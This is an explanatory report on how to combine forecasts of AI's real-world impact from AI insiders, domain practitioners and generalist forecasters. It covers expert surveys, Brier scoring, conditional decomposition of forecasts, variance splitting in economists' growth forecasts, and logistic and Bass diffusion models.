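# Combining forecasts from AI insiders and domain practitioners about the real-world impact of AI

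## Who the two groups are and what each one knows

An impact forecast for artificial intelligence (AI) estimates how much AI systems will change an outcome such as employment, output or health, and by when. Governments, hospitals, unions and investors plan around these forecasts, but few people know enough to make a good one alone. People who build or study AI models know how fast the models improve, while people who work in a sector know what happens to new tools there. When the two groups' forecasts differ, anyone who has to act on them needs a way to combine them. Forecasting researchers use the term pooling for combining several forecasts into one by a stated rule.

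Experts disagree about how much AI will contribute to drug development. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and tests forecasters, asked a panel of experts about the drugs that US regulators will have recently approved by 2040. The experts estimated how much of the sales revenue from those drugs will come from ones discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. The top quarter of the experts said more than half, and the bottom quarter said less than a tenth (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

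Suppose an AI researcher and a manager of clinical trials both answer the question. The researcher says 60%, because models keep getting better at finding candidate molecules and 2040 is a long way off. The manager says 10%, because a molecule found in 2032 still has to go through years of testing in patients. Both reasons are good but incomplete. The researcher hasn't estimated how long trials take, and the manager hasn't estimated how good the molecules will be. Their quality matters even if trials never get shorter, because drugs that fail less often in testing would make up a growing share of approvals.

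Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss almost the same exchange in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that trials, more than discovery, are the bottleneck, but complain that people tend to stop there without asking the obvious next question of whether anyone can make trials faster.

### Insiders, practitioners and generalists

In this report, an AI insider is someone who builds, trains or evaluates frontier AI models, or researches them closely. Examples include research staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind and evaluators at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can finish on their own. A domain practitioner works in, manages or regulates the sector where the AI would be used, such as a ward nurse, a hospital's purchasing manager, a judge or an official who reviews drug applications.

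Surveys of "experts" on AI mostly leave practitioners out. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. They sorted these people into computer science, economics, industry and policy, and found only small differences between the categories, few of them statistically significant. There was no category for nurses, teachers or trial lawyers, so the result provides little evidence about whether their professional background matters.

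Many people don't fit cleanly into either group. An engineer at a firm that sells AI to hospitals may never have trained a frontier model but has sat through a dozen purchasing meetings. That engineer's view on how long a hospital takes to buy something is worth hearing as a practitioner's, but it deserves less weight because the engineer wants the sale. An economist who studies diffusion (the spread of a technology through users and organisations over time) belongs to neither group but knows how long this took for earlier technologies. A programmer at an AI lab belongs to both, because they work in software and their employer builds the models.

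The person in that last case may be the ideal forecaster for questions about coding, but an AI lab is a very unusual workplace, where the newest tools arrive first and management is keen for staff to use them. Working with a tool every day also does not guarantee an accurate view of it. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up by 20%. The tools have advanced a great deal since, but the gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is a reason to ask any forecaster for measurements. The safest way to sort people is question by question, according to what evidence each person has that others lack.

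A third source is generalist forecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions rather than their subject knowledge. The most accurate are called superforecasters, a label Murphy and colleagues use for people who finished in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Generalists have practice in putting numbers on their beliefs, and their careers usually don't depend on the answer. Their weakness is that they are outsiders to a fast-moving subject. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better.

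They can catch up, though. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its survey and asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

AI systems can now do much of this generalist work. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute rated the best models roughly level with superforecasters on its own benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting site, with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals did better, but the margin was far too small to distinguish from luck.

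### What each group sees, and misses

Insiders see new models and capabilities before anyone else, sometimes long before they appear in a product. They also know the trends, such as how performance rises as developers use more computing power for training, and how quickly the length of task an agent can finish has been growing (by METR's measure, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025). And they see failures, including how often a model that does well in a demonstration goes wrong over many attempts. Much of this information never leaves the company. Sarma and colleagues point out that the labs hold the most informative data on how far AI speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes.

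Insiders tend to miss what happens to an AI tool after testing. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool from the health-records company Epic that was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It tested well but did badly in hospitals. Insiders also make confident forecasts about other people's jobs. In 2016, for example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Some insiders also have money or reputation at stake in rapid progress, which is a reason to check their forecasts but not to assume they are too high. Todd found that even the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic about recent capabilities.

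Practitioners know about friction, meaning anything in a sector that delays or limits the use of a tool. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about why professionals do or don't consult AI tools already available to them. The answers often concerned who takes the blame and whose workload grows. One interviewee described what happens when a court replaces expert testimony on reoffending with a computed risk score. A defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert, but when given a score is left asking "what am I supposed to do with that score?" Another interviewee said that using ChatGPT for legal work had become "a little shameful". Benchmarks don't capture either of these problems, which affect how fast law firms and courts adopt AI.

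Practitioners, in turn, know little about upcoming AI. They judge AI by the tool they last used, which may be two years behind what a lab is testing. All four interviewees with expert-level familiarity with AI had research as their main expertise, and none of the eleven whose main expertise was the sector itself reached that level. Opinions also changed with exposure. A medical interviewee recalled that clinicians showed little interest in AI at first but were now trying it, after one institution launched a secure language model across its hospital. So a practitioner who says "my colleagues would never use this" may be right, but only about an old product. The sample is also skewed toward people already engaged with AI, because Yu and colleagues found many candidates through collaborators and through articles the candidates had published on AI. Practitioners who have never thought about AI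 are more numerous and harder to reach.

### Capability, adoption and impact

Much of the disagreement between the groups arises because they forecast different things. Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions. Adoption is how widely and how often people use it in real work. Impact is the measured change in an outcome people care about. For a sepsis tool, capability is the share of cases it catches in a set of past patient records, adoption is the share of wards where staff act on its alerts, and impact is the change in deaths from sepsis.

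Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, noting that AI researchers typically forecast capability while economists forecast economic change. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at human level or better) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on the labour market until 2045 may both be right. Averaging their dates would give 2037 or 2038, which would not be a forecast of either event.

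Yu and colleagues split adoption further, into an organisation's decision to buy a tool, a professional's decision to consult it regularly, and reliance, which is the rate at which the professional replaces an initial judgment with the tool's output. A hospital may have bought the software for every ward even though few of its doctors use it. So a forecaster who says "80% of hospitals by 2030" and another who says "10% of diagnoses by 2030" do not necessarily disagree.

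AI can also have an impact before it is widely adopted. A few people can do serious damage with a model that finds flaws in software, which is why Sarma and colleagues advise basing security measures on what models can do and labour policy on observed economic effects. Wide adoption can also leave an outcome unchanged or make it worse, as the 19% slowdown among those developers shows.

### How to state a forecast and how to score one

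Forecasters state beliefs about yes-or-no events as probabilities. For quantities, they usually give a range and a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%, compared with roughly 4% in late 2024. Asked for a 25th percentile, the panel gave 9%, meaning the typical expert thought there was a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

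The forecasts vary both because each expert is unsure and because the experts disagree with one another. Across all the questions where the panel could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. A chart that shows only the experts' medians therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

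Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things given a 70% chance happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

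Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose ten hospitals each try an AI tool, and three go on to use it routinely. One forecaster gave every hospital a 30% chance. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, and its score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.21. A second forecaster, who knew something about the hospitals, gave 60% to five of them, including the three that kept the tool, and 0% to the other five. She is also perfectly calibrated, since three of the first five kept the tool and none of the others did, but her knowledge of the hospitals improves her score to (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.12.

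For comparison, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in their sample, a score of 0.101. The comparison is loose because scores depend on how hard the questions are, so two forecasters can be ranked only by their scores on the same questions. A larger difficulty is that nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. The experts who answered the question about drug revenue in 2040 will have no score on it for 14 years. Anyone weighing their answers today has to rely on scores from questions that resolve sooner and hope that skill carries over, though Sarma and colleagues warn that it may not.

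### What sets the pace

Behind many of these disagreements lie two broad views of what decides how soon AI changes an economy.

Sarma and colleagues set out the case that AI's real-world impact will depend mainly on how capable it becomes. Adoption is already fast by historical standards, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months of its launch. More capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. Competition between companies and between states would push slow adopters to catch up. If AI speeds up AI research, all of this could happen soon. They name Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a leading example of someone who expects rapid progress; in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. On this argument, the slow spread of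 earlier technologies is a poor guide to AI, because electric motors, for example, could not help factories reorganise around them.

On the other view, people and organisations determine how quickly AI changes the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separate new AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products, and argue that each moves at its own speed. They expect transformative effects to take decades. They class AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technology, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. By November 2026, writing with Bommasani, they were calling AI transformative and expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still held that the speed of human and organisational change would set the pace.

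The evidence so far does not settle whether change will be slow. Sarma and colleagues cite research on Danish workers that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024, which people who expect slow change can use as support. Their opponents can answer that electricity also took decades to show up in productivity figures, and that current statistics can't show the effects of much more capable systems.

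Neither view is exclusive to one of the two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief that capability decides everything.

The two groups disagree about whether a much better model would remove the frictions or be held up by them, and the answer probably differs from one friction to the next. Connecting a tool to a hospital's old records system is tedious technical work that a capable agent might do in an afternoon. But greater intelligence alone can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients, and a liability rule stays in force until a legislature or a court changes it. Practitioners can identify the frictions in their sector, and insiders are better placed to judge which of them involve work that models will soon do.

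## Splitting an impact forecast into questions each group can answer

A forecaster can use what insiders and practitioners each know by splitting an impact forecast into smaller questions and asking the people who know most about each one. Before that, everyone has to be forecasting the same outcome.

### Stating the outcome

"AI will transform nurses' paperwork by 2030" is a poor forecast because its author could claim success after almost any outcome. A good forecast specifies what to measure, where, by when, and who will publish the figure. Suppose a country's health ministry runs a yearly survey of how nurses spend their shifts. The forecast could be that nurses in the country's public hospitals will spend at least 20% less time on records in 2030 than in 2026, according to that survey.

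In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) wrote a precise question about US labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It specifies the dates (the beginning of 2030 and of 2050), who counts, and which monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics series to use. Some outcomes have no such series. Their question about how many work hours generative AI assists depends on other researchers repeating an earlier study, and if nobody does, a panel will choose a substitute. Their question on wealth contains a mistake, because its first line refers to the richest 10% of individuals and its details refer to the richest 10% of households.

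### Five steps from capability to impact

For most uses of AI, five things have to happen before an outcome changes. The table applies them to the nursing forecast, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Question | Who knows most | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task | Will an AI system write nursing records with no more errors than nurses make, by the end of 2027? | AI insiders | 90% |
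| The rules permit it | If so, will regulators and hospital insurers accept it by the end of 2028? | Regulators, hospital lawyers | 80% |
| Hospitals buy it and nurses use it | If so, will half of all wards use it on most shifts by the end of 2029? | Purchasing managers, ward nurses | 50% |
| Each use changes the result | If so, will it cut recording time on those wards by 40%? | Nurses, researchers who run trials | 60% |
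| The rest of the sector responds | If so, will the national figure still be 20% lower once hospitals have changed what they ask nurses to record? | Hospital managers, health economists | 70% |

Every question after the first asks for a conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. A purchasing manager can therefore answer the third question without any opinion on how fast AI is improving, and an AI researcher can answer the first without ever having seen a hospital contract. The probability that all five things happen is the product:

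P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

With the invented numbers this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 15%.

The last step is the easiest to forget. Hospitals might respond to faster records by demanding more of them, in which case nurses would save no time. Or another step might become the bottleneck. If discharging a patient takes six hours and the records account for one of them, instant records shorten the discharge by a sixth at most, however good the AI is. Economists call such bottlenecks weak links, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to them. It cites a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who expect automation to leave output only about 4% higher by 2040.

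Many impact forecasts are about amounts instead of events. The same chain then becomes a product of shares:

impact = share of the work AI can do × share of that work where people use it × gain per use × an adjustment for how everything else responds

The best-known example is a 2024 estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, which *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) describes along with thirteen others. Acemoglu assumed that 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumed that labour costs would fall by 27% on each automated task. Labour is only part of the cost of production (about 57%, judging from his total), so total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by 0.71% over the decade.

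A year earlier, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek had estimated an 18% gain, also over about ten years. They multiplied a 30% gain for people doing cognitive work by the roughly 60% of the economy that such work makes up. Their gain per task is almost the same as Acemoglu's, so the difference comes mainly from how much work AI affects. Acemoglu has AI able to help with 20% of work and firms automating 23% of that, while Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek have AI helping with 60% and firms using it for all of that. Anyone choosing between 0.71% and 18% can ask about these two shares separately, and how much firms will automate is a question for people who run firms.

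An estimate of the share of tasks AI can do may already account for adoption. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic. Both put AI-capable tasks at roughly 18–20% of wages, but Acemoglu counted tasks a current model could do in principle, while Anthropic counted tasks for which workers were already using its Claude models. Acemoglu's figure therefore needs to be multiplied by an adoption rate, but doing the same to Anthropic's would discount for adoption twice.

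### How the product goes wrong

Splitting a forecast more finely tends to lower it. Suppose a hospital manager divides "hospitals buy it and nurses use it" into budget approval, tender, contract, installation and training, and gives each a 90% chance. The product is 59%, but the same manager might well have said 80% if asked once about the whole step. Few people will give even a formality a 99% chance, so multiplying the chances for a long list of formalities lowers the forecast considerably. A step deserves its own question if it could plausibly fail and some identifiable group knows more about it than everyone else. It also helps to ask for the whole forecast directly and find out why it differs from the product.

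A subtler error is to multiply answers that aren't conditional. Suppose a hospital lawyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the system will work, and that regulators would accept a working system 80% of the time. If she is asked only "Will regulators accept AI-written records by 2028?", she will answer 48% (0.6 × 0.8). Multiplying that by the insider's 90% chance that the system works gives 43%, when the correct figure is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The 43% is too low because it includes her doubts about the technology, on which she is no expert.

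Multiplying average estimates can give the wrong answer even when each estimate is sound, because the quantities may be correlated. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI can do 80% of a job and 80% of firms use it; in the other, both figures are 20%. On average, AI can do 50% of the job and 50% of firms use it, and multiplying these averages suggests that AI reaches 25% of the work. The true average is 34%, because the high figures occur together. Better systems are usually easier to sell, so multiplying averages will tend to give too low an answer.

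Some people think capability and diffusion are linked closely enough to make the split misleading. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in Karger and colleagues' survey, accepts the split for the next few years in the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) but rejects it for forecasts more than ten years out. Sufficiently capable AI could staff new companies that displace the old ones, and then it would matter much less how long existing firms take to adopt a tool.

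This is also an example of a route that the chain leaves out. The product gives the probability of one path to the outcome, and there may be others. Nurses could use an unapproved tool on their own phones, or a ministry could abolish half the forms. If the 20% cut has a 10% chance of happening some other way when the five-step route fails, its probability rises from 15% to about 24% (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10). For the economy as a whole, the omitted route that people mention most is science. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Karger and colleagues' survey for general readers, reports that respondents in the top fifth for expected growth often cited AI-driven research breakthroughs. A task-by-task product like Acemoglu's has no term for such breakthroughs.

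### A survey that separated capability from effects

Splitting a forecast into steps shows where people disagree. For economic growth, Cunningham thinks they disagree about the first step, what AI will be able to do. The fourteen forecasts he compares range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to 30 points in a model from the research group Epoch AI, and their assumptions about capability vary just as widely. Acemoglu starts from the tasks that early language models could help with, while Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who get 18 points, assume that AI automates all work within 20 years. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," Cunningham wrote. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its list of disputed questions with which jobs AI can automate.

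Karger and colleagues tested this on individuals. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents read descriptions of three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and in some homes a robot can unload the dishwasher.
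- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and shrinks years of research into months or days.

A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people, and the instructions included a warning that regulation or habit might delay its use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave 45% to slow and 13% to rapid. The public's average for rapid, 18%, was the highest of any group. AI experts gave moderate and rapid a combined 62%, close to the economists' 61%.

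Respondents then forecast economic outcomes both unconditionally and assuming each scenario. The table gives group medians for annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years to each date, and for labour force participation. The first figure in each cell is unconditional and the second assumes rapid progress. For comparison, growth in the five years to 2025 was 2.4% a year and participation in January 2025 was 62.6%.

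| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

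AI experts and economists gave the same unconditional forecast of 2.5% annual growth to 2030. They differ most on 2050 under rapid progress, where AI experts expect 5.3% and economists 3.5%. An economy growing at 5.3% doubles in 13 years, while one growing at 3.5% takes 20. Even the AI experts' forecast is far below the 18% or 30% in the literature.

Economists expect rapid AI progress to take many people out of work. Karger and colleagues estimate the effect of AI at about ten million fewer workers by 2050, based on the difference between the economists' forecasts for the slow scenario (59.2%) and the rapid one (55.0%). They acknowledge that this estimate is rough. The slow scenario also includes plenty of AI, and the two scenarios would probably differ in ways other than the speed of progress. A conditional forecast includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the condition,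 whether or not the condition causes it.

Someone combining forecasts can recombine these answers. Weighting the economists' median 2030 growth forecasts for the three scenarios (2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%) by their own probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches their unconditional answer. Weighting the same forecasts by the probabilities of Bayesian Investor, a much more bullish forecaster who gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios 3%, 48% and 49% in a sister survey, gives 2.9%. So switching to an extreme optimist's view of AI progress adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Bayesian Investor's own median for growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32% a year, which must come almost entirely from a different view of what happens after the scenario arrives.

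### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues did this more formally. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios, leaving two cases, rapid and not rapid. Then they pooled everyone's probability distributions and divided the total variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

For example, an AI researcher might give the rapid scenario a 60% probability and expect growth of 5% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. An economist might give it 20% and expect growth of 3% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. In either case, each forecaster's uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

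The first part is that personal uncertainty about growth within a case, a variance of 1² = 1.

The second is disagreement about effects. In the rapid case, the researcher's answer counts three times as much as the economist's, because the researcher thinks that case is three times as likely as the economist does, so the pooled mean is 4.5%. The researcher's answer is 0.5 percentage points above the mean and the economist's is 1.5 below, so the variance is (3 × 0.5² + 1.5²) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The rapid case has an average probability of 40%, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. They agree about the other case, so it contributes zero.

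The remaining two parts depend on the gap between the pooled means of the two cases, which is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 points, or 6.25 when squared. The part from disagreement about which case will occur is the variance of the two stated probabilities multiplied by 6.25. Each probability is 0.2 away from their average, so this part is 0.2² × 6.25 = 0.25. The last part comes from each person's own uncertainty about which case will occur. For a probability p, that uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 for the researcher and 0.16 for the economist. The average is 0.20, so this part is 0.20 × 6.25 = 1.25.

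The four parts add up to 2.80. The table gives them as shares, then shows a variant of the example, then Karger and colleagues' result for economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Source of variance | Example | Same, with both rapid forecasts one point lower | Economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a case | 36% | 54% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a case | 11% | 16% | 16.1% |
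| Each person's uncertainty about which case will occur | 45% | 24% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which case will occur | 9% | 5% | 0.3% |

Among the real economists, disagreement about effects is about fifty times as large as disagreement about capability. Nearly all the rest is uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. The same ordering holds for every outcome the survey broke down this way, and for participation in 2050 disagreement about effects reaches 39.7%. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham has the ordering backwards.

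They have some support from the panel that Murphy and colleagues run, which answered an abridged version of the survey in February 2026. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely (the median economist gave it a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey), but their growth forecasts were about the same. The two samples contained different people, so this is only suggestive.

### How far to trust the result

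The middle column of that table shows a problem with the method. If both people lower their growth forecasts for the rapid case by one point, they still disagree just as much about the chance of rapid progress and about its effects. But the share attributed to disagreement about capability falls from 9% to 5%, and the share attributed to effects rises. Disagreement about which scenario will occur gets a small share whenever people expect similar growth in all of them.

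The results published by Karger and colleagues imply that economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point faster in the rapid case than in the other one. With a gap that small, disagreement about capability could hardly have contributed more to the variance than disagreement about effects, which contributed 0.36. Even if half the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain against it, disagreement about capability would have contributed only about 0.24. The small gap is itself a finding about what economists expect, since they seem to think that a world of superhuman AI would grow only slightly faster. The 0.3% adds little to that finding, and it doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

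The 0.3% mostly leaves out that disagreement, because the calculation groups slow and moderate progress together. If two economists agree completely about effects but one expects slow progress and the other moderate, their growth forecasts for the combined case will differ, and the method counts the difference as a disagreement about effects. Going by the published quartiles and medians, the method misplaces perhaps one or two per cent of the total variance this way. That is several times the 0.3% but far short of 16.1%, so the conclusion for 2030 holds.

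Splitting the forecast this way is much less reliable for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the following twenty years open. Two people can both accept the rapid scenario while one expects progress to stop there and the other expects it to continue. Any difference this makes to their forecasts is then counted as disagreement about effects. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, so the scenario hardly affected that forecast for 2050. Different assumptions about AI after 2030 may also explain much of the gap between 5.3% and 3.5% in the forecasts of AI experts and economists.

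The scenarios are also ambiguous for 2030 itself, since each one combines software with robots. Karger and colleagues read the written explanations and found that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They take this consistency as a sign that the ambiguity did little harm. But many answers "given rapid progress" were about a world with excellent software and mediocre robots, which is different from the world the scenario describes.

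Two features of the survey probably narrowed the differences between the growth figures. Respondents saw charts of past growth while they answered, and Karger and colleagues say people may have kept their forecasts too close to those charts. Bayesian Investor suspects many of the forecasts are too cautious by a factor of about ten, and blames the same habit. The pooled distributions also cap growth at 10% a year, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, and this shrinks the gap between scenarios for people who expect explosive growth.

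Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey, and only 30 of those worked in the AI industry. Bayesian Investor wonders whether the AI company employees willing to give up a day of work were those who saw the least happening. Like Murphy and colleagues' panel, the survey had no category for practitioners, so the people closest to the frictions had no say on its largest source of disagreement, which was what happens once capable AI exists. Economists often justified modest forecasts by pointing to the slow spread of electricity and computers. This is a reasonable argument from history, but it doesn't replace asking a hospital how long it takes to change a records system.

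Cunningham's findings and those of Karger and colleagues can both be right because they studied different groups. Among published models, which range from "AI does some of today's tasks" to "AI does everything", assumptions about capability explain much of the spread. Among 69 economists answering the same questions about 2030, opinions about AI's effects matter more. Which matters more for a particular pair of forecasts has to be checked each time. The quickest way is the swap described above, combining one person's scenario probabilities with the other's conditional forecasts to see how far the answer moves.

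### Asking what will happen, or what a panel will say

Forecasting a scenario requires a way to tell whether it came true. No official statistic in 2031 will classify AI progress as "moderate", so Murphy and colleagues, who used the same three scenarios in 2025, asked respondents what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the experts' probability of rapid progress. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, and the researchers changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

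A respondent's best answer can differ a lot from her own probability of rapid progress. Someone might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 25% to pick "rapid" even if it doesn't. Under the squared-error scoring that Murphy and colleagues use, her best answer is the average of those two shares weighted by her probabilities, which is 37%. If they had scored by the absolute size of the error, it would have been 25%. Many respondents probably gave their plain probability instead, and at least one superforecaster later admitted doing so, so the published average mixes answers to different questions.

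Karger and colleagues asked a cleaner version of the question: how likely is it that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match? The answer is at least a probability, but it also reflects the panel's possible mistakes. If the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time when it was true and 15% of the time when it wasn't, a forecaster who gives "rapid" a 20% chance of being true should answer 30%.

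The researchers had sensible reasons for involving a panel. They want a vote in 2030 to settle who was right, and they argued that a stubborn expert's guess about what colleagues will conclude can be more informative than the expert's own opinion. But two people with opposite beliefs can give the same answer to a question about a vote, one because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and the other because he thinks panels vote more or less at random. The critics proposed asking separately for the respondent's own probability, the chance that the panel picks each scenario, and the share of the panel that would agree if the respondent turned out to be right. The first answer is the one to use in a forecast, and the other two allow scoring.

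Critics also complained that the lowest scenario already assumed a great deal of progress and that respondents could not choose less. One of the researchers replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Wording can greatly change the answers to this kind of survey. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples such as lightning strikes.

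A forecast about a single sector can usually replace broad scenarios with a condition that is as easy to check as the outcome. A purchasing manager has little to interpret in "Suppose that by the end of 2027 an AI system writes nursing records with no more errors than nurses, in a blind comparison on 1,000 shifts." An insider can estimate the probability of the same condition, and in 2028 anyone can look up whether it was met.

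## Starting from how fast past technologies spread

The nursing example in the previous section used an invented 50% chance that half of all wards will use an AI records system on most shifts by the end of 2029. Estimating that chance means guessing how fast a tool will spread, and there is plenty of data on how fast earlier tools spread. A forecaster can use that data to set a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. It helps to write the base rate down before talking to AI insiders or practitioners, because a confident 90% from an AI lab or 5% from a hospital is hard to ignore afterwards.

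### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The use of a new technology usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users run out. The standard curve for this is the logistic:

s(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share of potential users who use the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share who will eventually use it. Use reaches half the ceiling in year m, r is the speed of the climb, and e is the constant 2.718. Because r is hard to interpret, it is easier to talk about T, the number of years use takes to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. T = 4.39 ÷ r, where 4.39 is the natural logarithm of 81.

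The 81 comes from the odds, which are the ratio of current users to people who will become users later. At 10% of the ceiling the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every year.

Suppose that 3% of wards use an AI records system today and that all of them eventually will. The odds of use are now 3 to 97, and they grow 81-fold as use climbs from 10% to 90%. If that climb takes 20 years, five years is a quarter of it, so the odds grow by the fourth root of 81, which is 3. They reach 9 to 97, or about 8.5% of wards. If the climb takes 10 years, five years is half of it, so the odds grow ninefold to 27 to 97, or about 22% of wards. The last column of the table also assumes a 10-year climb, but only 30% of wards ever adopt the system.

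| Years from now | 20-year climb | 10-year climb | 10-year climb, ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 22% | 15% |
| 10 | 22% | 71% | 27% |
| 15 | 46% | 96% | 30% |

On a logistic curve people adopt only because others already have, which leaves nobody to go first. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass fixed this by adding a second reason to adopt:

share of eventual adopters who adopt this year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

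F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the share who have not. The number p measures outside influence, such as advertising or an order from head office, and q measures imitation. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann reviewed 213 fitted Bass curves in 1990 and found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q.

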